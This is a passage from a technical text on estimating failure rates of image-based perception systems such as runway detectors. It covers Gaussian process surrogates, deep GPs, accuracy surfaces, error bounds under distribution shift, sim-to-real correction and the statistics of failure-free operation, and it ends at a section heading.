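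A tester can check a kernel against results that were not used for fitting. Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, recommends the Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (y − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − m),

where y lists the held-out results, m the predictions for them and S the predicted covariances. If the model is right, D² follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of held-out results. In one experiment with 80 held-out points from a fairly rough function, a squared-exponential kernel gave D² = 129, which would happen by chance about 4 times in 10,000. Its average prediction was adequate, so a check of the prediction error alone might well have passed it. A rougher kernel gave 85.8, and the kernel that had generated the data gave 80.7.

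Such a check is well worth running, and it needs only the held-out labels. In an earlier project, a search algorithm with a poor kernel took 136 rounds to reach its target, but only 18 when it revised the kernel whenever new results were too improbable. But Ngom warns that sparse validation data can validate predictions over long distances without validating those over short ones. In the example above, held-out tests at x = −0.75 and x = 0.75 would look fine with or without the dip.

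### Letting the smoothness vary

An image model may behave steadily under most conditions and change abruptly under a few, as the centreline tracker did when the aircraft's shadow reached the runway. In *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes*, Booth, Renganathan and Gramacy (2023) describe how a stationary kernel fitted to such a function smooths out the abrupt change, puts ripples in the flat parts, or does some of both. *Deep Gaussian Process Emulation and Uncertainty Quantification for Large Computer Experiments* (2024) gives an example of this difficulty with a function as simple as a step up at 0.3 and back down at 0.7.

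Input warping stretches the input axis where the function changes quickly and compresses it where the function changes slowly, then fits an ordinary Gaussian process to the warped inputs. If the tester stretches the interval between x = −0.25 and x = 0.25 tenfold, a length scale of 1 on the new axis is equivalent to 0.1 on the old one there. This works if somebody knows where to stretch. For example, an engineer who expects failures at dusk can stretch the hours around sunset before seeing any results.

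Partitioning divides the input space into regions and fits a separate Gaussian process in each. The treed Gaussian process of *Adaptive design and analysis of supercomputer experiments* (2008) learns the division from the data and can represent a jump at the border between two regions. It assumes that the response is stationary within each region, and each region needs enough tests to fit its own process. *Nonstationary Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2023) reviews both approaches and gives the example of a rocket re-entering the atmosphere, where the simulated response has a sharp ridge that a stationary model cannot follow.

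A deep Gaussian process learns the warp. In the two-layer version, one set of Gaussian processes maps the original inputs x to new coordinates w(x), and another Gaussian process maps w(x) to the margin. Booth and colleagues draw thousands of warps compatible with the data, make a prediction with each, and average the predictions. The variance of the final prediction is the average of the variances under each warp plus the variance of the mean predictions across warps. Unlike an ordinary Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, a deep Gaussian process can give a larger variance near an observed drop than on a plateau at the same distance from the nearest test.

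Doubling all the warped coordinates and the second layer's length scale gives the same predictions, so the data cannot determine both the scale of the coordinates and the length scale. *Efficient Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates via Mini-Batch Latent MAP Estimation* (2026) fixes the variance of the first layer at one for this reason. It also estimates a most probable warp instead of sampling thousands, which reduces the computation but loses the direct measure of how much the sampled warps differ.

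The tester can also keep a stationary kernel and average over its length scale. If ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 0.1 have equal prior probability, observing the two margins of 0.3 lowers the probability of ℓ = 0.1 to 31%, and the average chance of failure at x = 0 is 15%. This is far more sensible than choosing the better-fitting length scale and reporting 1 in 10¹². But the average depends almost entirely on the prior. If the prior probability of the short length scale is 1%, the average falls to 0.2%, and if it is one in a million, the average falls to 2 in 10 million. The band of Capone and colleagues also relies on such a prior.

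All four remedies need either tests on both sides of an abrupt change or information from someone who expects it. If every labelled image passes by a wide margin, nothing in the data will lead a deep Gaussian process to stretch one part of the input space more than another, or a treed one to split it.

### Reliability experiments with deep Gaussian processes

Booth and colleagues compared deep and stationary Gaussian processes on functions with known failure regions. They measured sensitivity, the share of failing inputs the surrogate classifies as failing. In the main comparison, both surrogates used sampled kernel parameters and the same rule for choosing tests, so only the model differed. The rule favors inputs with both an uncertain pass-or-fail prediction and a large standard deviation, and picks at random among the best compromises between the two.

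The first function has two flat plateaus with a steep drop between them, and the failure boundary lies on the drop. In each of 50 repetitions with two inputs, each surrogate started with 5 tests and added 25 more. The deep Gaussian process performed about as well as the stationary one at first, but soon performed better and continued to do so. Its advantage appeared larger with five inputs and 150 tests. It also performed clearly better with 300 tests on another two-input function, which has a more intricate failure boundary.

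A three-layer model matched the two-layer model's median sensitivity on the two-input plateau, but it took twice as long to compute and its worst runs were poorer, which Booth and colleagues attribute to over-fitting. A faster, approximate method of fitting deep Gaussian processes that is popular in machine learning performed poorly with so few data.

The most realistic test was a simulation of air flowing past a wing section near the speed of sound, with seven inputs. A design failed if its lift was less than three times its drag. The experiment started with 100 evenly spread runs and used the deep Gaussian process to choose 400 more. After about 200 runs in total, the deep Gaussian process classified designs better than any of the surrogates fitted to 500 evenly spread runs, a saving of nearly 12 hours of computing. The experiment had 10 repetitions.

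These results favour deep Gaussian processes when the failure boundary lies on an abrupt change. Booth and colleagues caution that a stationary model may suffice if the boundary is simple or the failure region very small, and that a deep one can over-fit a function that is smooth throughout. Their sensitivity measure weights all failing inputs equally, however often they occur in use, so it is not a failure probability.

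Booth and Renganathan's *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) does estimate a failure probability. It uses a four-input version of the plateau function with p = 0.00043 and 200 runs in total, 30 of them evenly spread. In the first stage, a deep Gaussian process maps the boundary until the estimate changes by less than the random error of the Monte Carlo pool. The remaining runs go to the pool points with the least certain classification, and their real outcomes replace the predictions, much as in Li and Xiu's hybrid method. Over 30 repetitions, this was more accurate than using every run to map the boundary, and far less variable than importance sampling. Booth and Renganathan later returned to importance sampling with the method described earlier.

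In one failed attempt, they trained the first surrogate on random draws from the operating distribution and chose later tests from the same pool. Nearly all the draws came from common, safe conditions, so the initial fits were too poor for the later tests to correct. A surrogate needs some tests in the outer parts of the input space to learn the function's shape there. This failure matters more for recorded images, because footage from ordinary driving or flying resembles those random draws and the tester cannot add the missing conditions on request.

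### Accuracy surfaces

A buyer of an image classifier may want to know how it performs at night in the city, but the seller may have only one accuracy figure for a general test set. In *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations*, Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi (2021) estimate a separate accuracy, 1 − r(x), for every combination of attributes. They start with a small labelled set and choose further images to label from a large unlabelled pool.

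The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. For two classifiers that label faces as male or female, the researchers used 12 yes-or-no attributes, such as eyeglasses, hat and blurred image, which give 4,096 combinations. Only 398 of them had at least five images in a pool of about 150,000. For two classifiers of animals, with the animal and five kinds of background as attributes, 176 of 320 combinations had at least five images.

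The surrogate gives each combination of attributes a beta distribution, which is a probability distribution between 0 and 1. Its mean is the estimated accuracy, and its scale works like the number of labelled images behind that estimate. One Gaussian process smooths the means across combinations, and another smooths the scales. Both measure distance in a learned embedding of the attributes.

The plain version had two faults. First, in a small demonstration with ten combinations, four with 20 labels each and six with one, the fitted scale was between 10 and 12 for all ten, so the surrogate was about as confident after one label as after 20. Piratla and colleagues added a term that ties the scales to the label counts, which reduced the scale to about 1.5 for combinations with one label. Second, noisy results from rare combinations made the fitted length scale too short, so they averaged the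 results of any combination with fewer than five labels with those of its three nearest neighbours. In the demonstration, this reduced the squared error by 70% but increased the bias.

The table compares the full method with two simpler ones, each given the same 2,000 randomly chosen labels. It shows the typical error in percentage points, first for all combinations and then for the 50 on which the classifier was least accurate. The conversion from the published squared errors assumes they are in hundredths, the only unit that fits accuracies between 0 and 1.

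| Classifier | One overall accuracy | Separate estimate per combination | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, smaller training set | 23 / 39 | 26 / 39 | 22 / 32 |
| Animals, larger training set | 18 / 31 | 21 / 32 | 17 / 24 |
| Faces, first classifier | 11 / 29 | 13 / 29 | 12 / 20 |
| Faces, second classifier | 23 / 60 | 22 / 55 | 21 / 48 |

Smoothing helps most where the classifier is worst, which is where a safety engineer would look, but the typical error there is still 20 to 48 percentage points. Piratla and colleagues report that squared error falls by an average of 80% compared with existing methods, but with equal labels it falls by 9% to 35% compared with separate estimates.

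Weighting each combination by its number of images in the pool reverses the ranking. For all four classifiers, the full method then did worse than a single overall accuracy, because a few common combinations dominate and the smoothing distorts them. A tester who wants only the overall failure rate, and whose labelled images are a random sample from operation, can count the failures instead. The surface becomes useful when the mix of conditions differs from the mix in the labelled sample.

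The reference values are also rough. Piratla and colleagues treated the observed accuracy as the true accuracy for any combination with at least five images, although five passes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. They left out the 3,698 face combinations with fewer than five images, where a tester would depend on the surrogate most. They also report only squared errors, so the study does not show whether the surrogate's uncertainty intervals contained the true accuracies as often as they should.

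The method chooses the next image to label from the combination with the largest variance, so the accuracy of the resulting estimates gives indirect evidence about the uncertainty. With the plain version, these estimates were often worse than those from treating every combination separately, but the two corrections fixed this in most cases. Many of the attributes came from other classifiers rather than from people, and correcting for those classifiers' errors also improved the estimates. Fog can still cause the detector to miss a pedestrian and the attribute classifier to fail to record the fog.

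### Error bounds for a trained regressor

Some image models return a number, such as the distance from a runway's centreline, and fail when the error is too large. Savvides, Luu and Puolamäki (2024), in *Error bounds for any regression model using Gaussian processes with gradient information*, derive an upper bound on the expected squared error of a fixed model of this kind, whatever its type, at a single new input. The bound assumes that the true function is a random draw from a Gaussian process prior, unlike the error bands that use a norm, which treat the function as fixed.

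The user doesn't have to choose a kernel. The bound covers every stationary kernel that is smooth enough, as long as the user supplies upper limits on the variance of the function and on its average squared slope. For a function with variance 1 and tests without noise, the limit on the Gaussian process variance at a new input is

s²(x) ≤ sin²(cd) if cd ≤ π/2, and 1 otherwise,

where d is the distance to the nearest tested input and c is the limit on the root-mean-square slope. In the example with two passes, d is 0.25 at x = 0. A length scale of 1 corresponds to c = 1, which gives a variance limit of 0.061, about 30 times the exact value. A length scale of 0.1 corresponds to c = 10, and the limit is 1, so the tests say nothing about x = 0. The user no longer has to defend a formula for the kernel, but still has to say how steep the function is.

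The bound on the squared error is the sum of the noise, this variance limit and the square of a limit on the bias, which is the difference between the trained model's prediction and that of the unknown Gaussian process. Savvides and colleagues checked the limits on synthetic data with 50 training points and known slopes. The variance limit always held, and typically exceeded the true variance by four to six times the median true variance. The general bias limit also always held, but for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it exceeded the true bias by 40 to 50 times the median bias. A tighter version reduced this to 7 to 10 times, but it requires training inputs so far apart that their outputs are nearly unrelated.

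Savvides and colleagues then applied the tighter version to 12 real data sets, using a random forest and a support vector machine on each. The data covered topics such as house prices, wine quality and molecular energies, with 5 to 90 inputs and 117 to 6,192 training rows. None of the data sets consisted of images. They report that the bound was valid for all 12 because it exceeded the observed squared error "on average".

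This result is weaker than it sounds because an average can be positive while individual errors exceed the bound, and the paper does not state how often they did. The true slopes were unknown, so the researchers estimated them from the trained model's predictions. If the model has smoothed over an abrupt change, its slopes there are too gentle, and the bound becomes too tight where the model is wrong. The researchers also set the noise variance to the model's average squared error on the test data, which a tester would not know before labelling those data.

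The bound did better as a warning signal. In a separate experiment, the researchers split each data set so that the test rows differed from the training rows, and used the bound to pick out large errors. The probability that it ranked a large error above a small one was between 55% and 92%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 22 of 24 cases, it was more accurate than the plain distance from the centre of the training data.

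Even a valid bound on the expected squared error gives only a loose limit on the failure rate. If that bound is U and the model fails when its error exceeds t, the chance of failure is at most U/t² by Markov's inequality. With a root-mean-square error of at most 1 foot and a tolerance of 10 feet, the limit is 1 in 100. To get a limit of 1 in 10,000 with the same tolerance, the root-mean-square error would have to be guaranteed to be no more than about an inch.

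## When deployment differs from the test conditions

Every estimate and bound so far applies to the operating distribution π that the tests represent. A detector tested at one airport and installed at another will receive inputs from a different distribution π′, and its failure probability there, p′, may be much higher than p. How much we can learn about p′ from the old tests depends on what has changed.

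### Three kinds of shift

Take the detector that misses the runway on one foggy approach in five and never in clear air. With fog on 1% of approaches, p is 0.002. Three things can go wrong after the tests:

- **Changed frequencies.** The detector moves to a coastal airport with fog on 10% of approaches. It behaves as before, but p′ is 0.02.
- **New conditions.** The new airport has snow on 2% of approaches, and nobody has tested the detector in snow. Snow could add anything from nothing to 0.02 to the failure probability.
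- **Changed failures.** The airline fits a new camera with less contrast, and the detector now misses the runway on half of all foggy approaches. With fog still on 1% of approaches, p′ is 0.005, although the weather records look the same as before.

A surrogate works well when the frequencies of conditions change. It predicts a chance of failure for each set of conditions, and the tester can average these predictions over π′ instead of π without running new tests. The new average can be less accurate, however. Active sampling runs few tests on a condition that accounts for one approach in 100,000, because an error there hardly affects p. If the same condition accounts for one approach in 100 at the new airport, the tester should run more tests there before trusting the new average.

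Far from the tested conditions, the Gaussian process returns to its prior. In the runway example, with passes at 1 and 3 miles and a length scale of 1 mile, the predicted margin at 6 miles is 0.05 with a standard deviation of 1.00. The predicted chance of failure is therefore 48%, which fairly reflects the lack of data. But AK-MCS counts a pass wherever the predicted margin is positive, so it would count every approach at 6 miles as safe. The prior may also be optimistic. If the tester sets the prior mean to +1, the average of the two results, the predicted chance of failure at 6 miles falls to 16% without any test there.

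The Gaussian process's standard deviation does not rise when the detector's failures change. It depends on which inputs were tested, so it stays close to zero at a tested input even after the airline has replaced the camera. Comparing old and new images can show a difference in contrast, but not whether the detector fails more often.

Whether a change counts as a new condition or as a change in failures under the same conditions depends on which variables the tester records. For NASA's centreline tracker, the afternoon shadow is a new condition if time of day is an input to the surrogate. Otherwise, it changes the failures under the same recorded conditions.

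Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, make a similar distinction for systems that act on what they perceive. A new control policy can take an aircraft into different positions without changing how often the detector errs at each one. They consider this less dangerous than deployment shift, their term for a change in the error rates at each position.

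### What a limit on the shift buys

Suppose that no condition is more than L times as frequent in deployment as in testing, so that π′(x) ≤ L π(x) everywhere, and that the failure rate r(x) in each condition stays the same. Then

p′ = ∫ r(x) π′(x) dx ≤ L ∫ r(x) π(x) dx = L p.

The failure rate rises by at most a factor of L, whatever the shape of the failure regions. It rises by the full factor at the coastal airport, because all the failures occur in fog and fog is ten times as frequent there.

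A confidence bound on p can be multiplied by L in the same way. To show that p′ is below 1 in 10,000 with L = 10, the tester needs about 300,000 tests without a failure, instead of 30,000. In the fog example, the extra tests are needed because only 3,000 of the 300,000 take place in fog. Those 3,000 limit the failure rate in fog to 1 in 1,000, so with fog on a tenth of approaches, failures in fog can add at most 1 in 10,000 to p′.

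The other two kinds of shift add terms of their own. Let v be the share of deployment that falls in untested conditions, and h the amount that higher failure rates in tested conditions add to p′. Splitting the integral into tested and untested conditions gives

p′ ≤ L p + v + h,

where L now refers to the tested conditions only. The tester can estimate v from unlabelled records. If 3,000 independent records from deployment all fall within the tested range, v is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Estimating h takes labelled results from deployment, or an assumption.

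L is hard to establish because it has to hold even in the rarest conditions. The tests of Xwing's runway detector assumed glide slope angles with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If another airport has a mean of 3.22 degrees and the same standard deviation, the density at 7 degrees, the steepest angle tested, is 31 times higher there, even though the two distributions are hard to tell apart by eye.

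### Why rare failures are so exposed

Researchers often measure a shift by an average over all inputs instead of the largest ratio. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = ∫ π′(x) ln(π′(x)/π(x)) dx,

whose unit is the nat. It is zero if the distributions are identical. For the two distributions of glide slope angles it is about 0.1.

To turn D into a limit on p′, sort all inputs into two groups, those on which the system fails and those on which it passes. Merging inputs into groups can never increase the divergence, so

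p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) ≤ D.

The largest p′ that satisfies this inequality is the worst case. The table compares it with the limit for L = 2.

| Failure probability in testing | Worst case if L = 2 | Worst case if D = 0.001 nats | Worst case if D = 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 1.5% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.27% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 2.3% |
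| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 1.2% |

If the deployment distribution diverges from the test distribution by 0.1 nats, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to about 1.2%, a 12,000-fold increase. This happens when the shift moves 1.2% of the operating probability into the failure region and leaves the relative frequencies of all other inputs unchanged. The divergence stays small because it uses the logarithm of the ratio of deployment to test probability, weighted by how often each input occurs in deployment. The failure region therefore contributes about 0.11 nats, which is 1.2% of the natural logarithm of 12,000 (9.4).

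Improving the detector on the test distribution from p = 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million only halves the worst-case failure rate when D is 0.1 nats. To guarantee that a rate of 1 in a million at most doubles in deployment, the tester would have to show that D is below 0.0000004 nats, which is not possible with any realistic sample of images.

Measures that compare probabilities by subtraction have the same weakness. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) bounds a classifier's error after a shift by adding the average change in the correct labels and the total variation distance to its error before the shift. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A distance of 1% is small by most standards, but adding it to a failure rate of one in a million gives a bound of just over 1%.

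These bounds are worst cases, and knowing more about the shift gives a better answer. Suppose the runway detector fails exactly when the angle exceeds 4.26 degrees, so that p = 0.0058. Moving the mean to 3.22 degrees raises the failure probability to 1.9%. The divergence bound allows 6.4%, and the bound with L = 31 allows 18%. We can combine the two ideas to get a tighter bound by choosing a smaller L and counting every approach where the density ratio exceeds L as a failure. With L = 5, these are the approaches steeper than about 4.9 degrees, which make up 0.03% of the new distribution, so the bound is 5 × 0.58% + 0.03% = 2.9%. A tester who knows both distributions and trusts the surrogate can reweight it and get 1.9%.

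### What the old tests cannot show

Even a cleverer method cannot, in general, learn about deployment from old test results and unlabelled new images. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their learner receives labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled examples from the new one, and has to produce a classifier for the new one. A tester who fits a surrogate to old results and uses it to predict passes and failures in deployment is in the same position.

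They examine three assumptions:

1. The same input has the same label in both distributions, an assumption known as covariate shift.
2. The two distributions of inputs are close, as measured by the classifiers the learner may choose from.
3. One of these classifiers has a low error on both distributions.

It is enough for learning that the two input distributions are close and one classifier does well on both, but covariate shift with only one of these conditions is not enough. For any learner and any number of examples, there is then a case where, with probability at least one half, the classifier gets at least half of the new inputs wrong.

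In the proof, the old inputs lie at odd multiples of a tiny step along a line, and the new inputs lie at even multiples. The step is so small that the two distributions look almost identical, but no input occurs in both. The detector passes on all the old inputs. Because the new inputs are all different, the same-label assumption holds whether the detector passes on all of them or fails on all of them. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so a 95% upper bound on p′ that is valid in both must equal 1 at least 95% of the time.

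A real detector will not alternate like this along a line of distances. A valid Lipschitz constant or a suitable kernel rules out such alternation by requiring neighbouring inputs to have similar margins. The tester then relies entirely on that requirement, which unlabelled images cannot confirm. The same-label assumption alone is of little use for images, because a deployed camera almost never records exactly the same pixels as a test image.

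In two further examples of reweighting in the paper, the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the new ones all lie in a short stretch at the upper end. In the first, the labels in that stretch are unchanged, and reweighting the old results reduces the classifier's error on the new inputs from 100% to almost zero. In the second, those labels have flipped, and reweighting raises the error from zero to almost 100%. Reweighting is right when only the frequencies of inputs have changed, but it can be disastrous when the inputs that fail have also changed. The learner has the same data in both examples, so the data do not show which has happened.

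*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed for learning grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. However, most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from deployment, which a camera in service collects with little extra effort.

Some researchers think hardness results for learning under distribution shift sound worse than they are. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that a widely cited hardness proof has no implications for the most important problems, those that could be learned efficiently without a shift. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare cases, so they put a joint prior on the old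 distribution, new distribution and labels, and study the average error. Their lower bound on any learner's error depends on how uncertain the new labels remain after the learner has seen the data. If the two labels are still equally likely at every new input, the bound is one half.

This average is a sensible way to compare learning problems, and it resembles a Gaussian process's estimate of a 48% chance of failure at 6 miles. But it is a poor basis for a safety bound, which has to cover hard but rare cases. It also requires a prior over shifts that nobody has much evidence for.

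### Intervals for detection rates

Some methods put confidence intervals on error rates instead of predicting individual outcomes. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, the automatic emergency braking study mentioned earlier, uses an exact binomial interval in each distance bin. To keep the probability that any interval misses its true value to at most α, it allows each of the b bins a miss probability of α/b. It then widens each interval by the change in detection probability within the bin, estimated by logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the detection results. A model checker, a program that searches all behaviours a model allows, uses the widened intervals to find the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision.

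The proof assumes that the widening is at least as large as the true variation within the bin. In the experiments without widening, the calculated range contained the true value only when the bins were narrow. The researchers also tried using the regression's own confidence intervals instead of counting within bins. This worked almost perfectly for a simulated detector whose true detection curve was logistic. The real YOLOv11 network's curve had a different shape, and the regression's intervals gave invalid results for narrow bins.

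The full method also passed a modest test of changed frequencies. The researchers collected the detection data at a steady 6 metres per second, starting about 210 metres from the parked car, then used the model to predict braking from 20 metres per second, starting at 50 metres. The brake failed in 330 of 500 such runs, giving a 95% interval of 62% to 70% for the collision probability. The calculated range contained this interval. A model with a separate rate for each distance can handle the change because it does not depend on how long the car spends at each distance.

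The obstacle was the same model of car in the same simulator throughout, so the experiment did not test whether failures change with a different obstacle or simulator. Each 5-metre bin also contains about nine frames from every approach. The binomial formula treats these frames as independent tests, so the intervals may be too narrow.

Scarbro and Mangal use similar intervals to block unsafe actions while a system is running, and argue that the intervals also protect against changed error rates. Any such protection is accidental, because the width of a binomial interval reflects the number of tests, not the size of any likely change. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1.5% after 200 tests without a miss, and 0.015% after 20,000. If a new camera raises the miss rate to 1%, the true rate is still inside the first interval but far outside the second. A tester who wants protection against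 changed error rates has to widen the interval deliberately and justify by how much. Scarbro and Mangal explicitly state that their safety guarantee applies if the true error rates lie within the intervals.

### Checking the old model in a new environment

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) check whether a model built in one environment is still valid in another. They build an interval model from data in the original environment and compute a lower bound on the probability of success. They then collect labelled runs in the new environment and estimate how likely it is that the old intervals still contain the true error probabilities.

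For each tile, a small region of positions, the method starts with a uniform prior over the probabilities of the possible perception errors and updates it with the new results. The confidence that the old model still holds for that tile is the share of the updated distribution that lies inside the old intervals. The overall confidence is the median over all tiles.

The researchers tested the check on a simulated agent that had to reach a target on a square map without hitting two walls. The agent's estimate of the target's position was noisy, and they created a shift by adding a constant offset to that estimate. They collected 1,000 runs in each environment.

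| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Confidence that the old model holds |
|---|---|---|
| Four sets of runs without a shift | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Offset of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| Offset of 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| Offset of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The confidence was zero in all ten shifted environments, so the check separated them perfectly from the unshifted ones. But these shifts were easy to detect. Even the mildest cut the success rate by half, which simply counting successes would have revealed. Peper and colleagues left out offsets between 0 and 2.45, the small shifts that matter most for rare failures, because they could not establish whether the old model still applied there.

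The median may also hardly change if a shift affects the detector in fewer than half of the tiles, for instance only where the camera faces the sun. The researchers chose the median because the minimum over all tiles was unstable where data were scarce, but their theorem covers only the minimum, which is more conservative.

The guarantee is that the old model holds with a certain confidence and that, if it does, the system fails with probability at most β. To combine these into a single failure probability, a cautious tester has to assume that the system always fails if the model does not hold. At 78% confidence, this gives β + 22%. Claiming a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would require confidence above 99.99%, far higher than the method reached even without a shift.

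Counting failures in the new environment is simpler. A thousand runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, with no model needed. The old model for the unshifted environment guaranteed only that the agent would succeed at least 58% of the time. The interval model is more useful for calculations that counting cannot replace, such as predicting how a new controller would handle the same perception errors.

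None of the shifted environments involved images. A second system, a small simulated car that locates itself from a noisy picture, did use an image model, but the reported check used new runs at the original noise level. Peper and colleagues note that checking every tile separately takes a lot of data, and they expect a continuous model, such as a Gaussian process, to need less. Such a model would use results from one tile to inform estimates for its neighbours, but it would add another kernel to justify.

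### Simulated and real images

A detector tested in a simulator and used in an aircraft always faces a distribution shift. The simulator's runway, haze and lens are not the real ones, so the failure rate can differ even if the tester reproduces every recorded condition.

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) measured how well training on simulated images carries over to real ones. They trained the same type of detector on different sets of images, including simulated ones from X-Plane 12, a later version of the simulator used to test Xwing's detector. They then tested each detector on 200 daytime and 200 nighttime photographs from eight airports that were not in any training set. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding the runway and drawing the box around it accurately.

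| Training images | Real images by day | Real images at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, by day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 simulated, by day | 59.0 | not reported |
| 10,000 simulated, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real and simulated, with simulated nights | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The detector trained on simulated runways did as well on real runways in daylight as the detector trained on real ones, so the simulator clearly captures much of what a detector needs. This doesn't mean that a simulated image is as good as a real one, because the simulation-trained detector had ten times as many images and far more airports to learn from, and both detectors had already learned from ordinary photographs.

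Moving from day to night cut the detector's score from 58.6 to 15.2. Training on simulated nights recovered most of the loss, but the score remained 14 points below the daytime one. The gap may remain because the simulated nights were unrealistic or because real nights are harder, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Separating them would require testing one detector on simulated and real images of the same approaches.

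The scores also do not give a failure rate. Even if a detector found the runway in all of 200 independent night images, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.5%. With images from only eight airports, the claim would be weaker still.

Showing whether performance carries over from simulated to real images requires running the perception system on both. Measuring the realism of the images is not enough. Common realism scores pass real and simulated images through a neural network and compare the distributions of the resulting features. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulator for landings in very poor visibility, explains that these scores depend on the network and on the choice of images, and that a small overall difference does not show that the simulated images cover the variation in the real ones.

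Zhu and colleagues propose their own score, which measures whether, for example, a simulated coastal airport looks more like real coastal airports than like desert or urban ones. They don't present it as a safety threshold. The divergence bound gives another reason for caution when failures are rare. If the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that occurs on one approach in a thousand, an average over all images will barely change, yet that glare could cause most of the failures.

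### Correcting a simulator with paired tests

A few real tests can correct a simulator estimate if each has a simulated twin. The tester flies an approach, records the aircraft's position, the weather and the time, and renders the same approach in the simulator. The detector then processes both sets of images. Let R be 1 if it fails on the real approach and 0 otherwise, and let S be the same for the simulated one. The real failure probability is

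p_real = p_sim + E[R − S].

Many low-compute simulations give the simulated failure rate, p_sim, and paired simulated and real tests give the correction. If the pairs are a random sample of real operation and p_sim refers to the same operating distribution, the corrected estimate is right on average, however unrealistic the simulator is.

The precision of the paired estimate depends on how often the real and simulated outcomes disagree. Suppose the detector fails both in reality and in the simulator on 1.4% of approaches, only in reality on 0.6%, and only in the simulator on 0.1%. Then p_real is 2.0% and p_sim is 1.5%. With 1,000 real flights alone, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs and a very large number of extra simulations, it is 0.26 percentage points, which would take 2,800 real flights to match without a simulator. If real and simulated failures were unrelated,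 using the pairs would make the estimate less precise than counting the real failures alone.

A graded margin allows a correction from far fewer pairs. Suppose the simulated margins are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives a failure probability of 0.04%. In ten pairs, the real margin is lower by an average of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If this gap is also normal and unrelated to the simulated margin, the real margins have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.34. The failure probability is then 0.85%, twenty times the simulator's figure. With only ten pairs, the average gap is uncertain by about 0.11 in either direction at 95% confidence, and that uncertainty alone means the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.9%.

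If the gap varies with the conditions, the tester can fit a second Gaussian process to the differences between real and simulated margins and add its prediction to the simulator's result. This works well if the gap changes slowly, for example because real haze reduces contrast a little more than simulated haze at every distance. The second surrogate needs its own kernel and length scale, and there are even fewer results to fit them to. It will also miss a gap that occurs only in low sun unless one of the pairs was flown in low sun.

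Paired tests do less for a confidence bound. The detector can fail on a real approach only if it also fails on the simulated twin or if the two disagree, so

p_real ≤ p_sim + P(passes in the simulator but fails in reality).

If none of n random pairs shows such a disagreement, the last term is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Thirty pairs give a limit of 9.5%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 real flights, as many as a bound from real flights alone would need.

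## Evidence from systems in operation

Vehicles in service provide far more real tests than a test programme can run, and those tests come from the true operating distribution. But the evidence takes a long time to accumulate, and operators mostly learn about crashes, not about pedestrians or runways that the perception model missed.

### The arithmetic of failure-free operation

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a safety-critical computer would have to run to show that it was reliable enough. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, one copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. To meet that failure rate, software that reads its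 sensors ten times a second can fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. If failures occur at a constant rate and the observer starts from near-complete ignorance of it, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

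After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. An observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more without a failure essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before testing begins.

Autonomous cars are usually compared with the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n, so showing that it does no worse than the US rate takes 275 million miles without a death. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate safety this way. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer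 had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

### A fleet with 270 million miles

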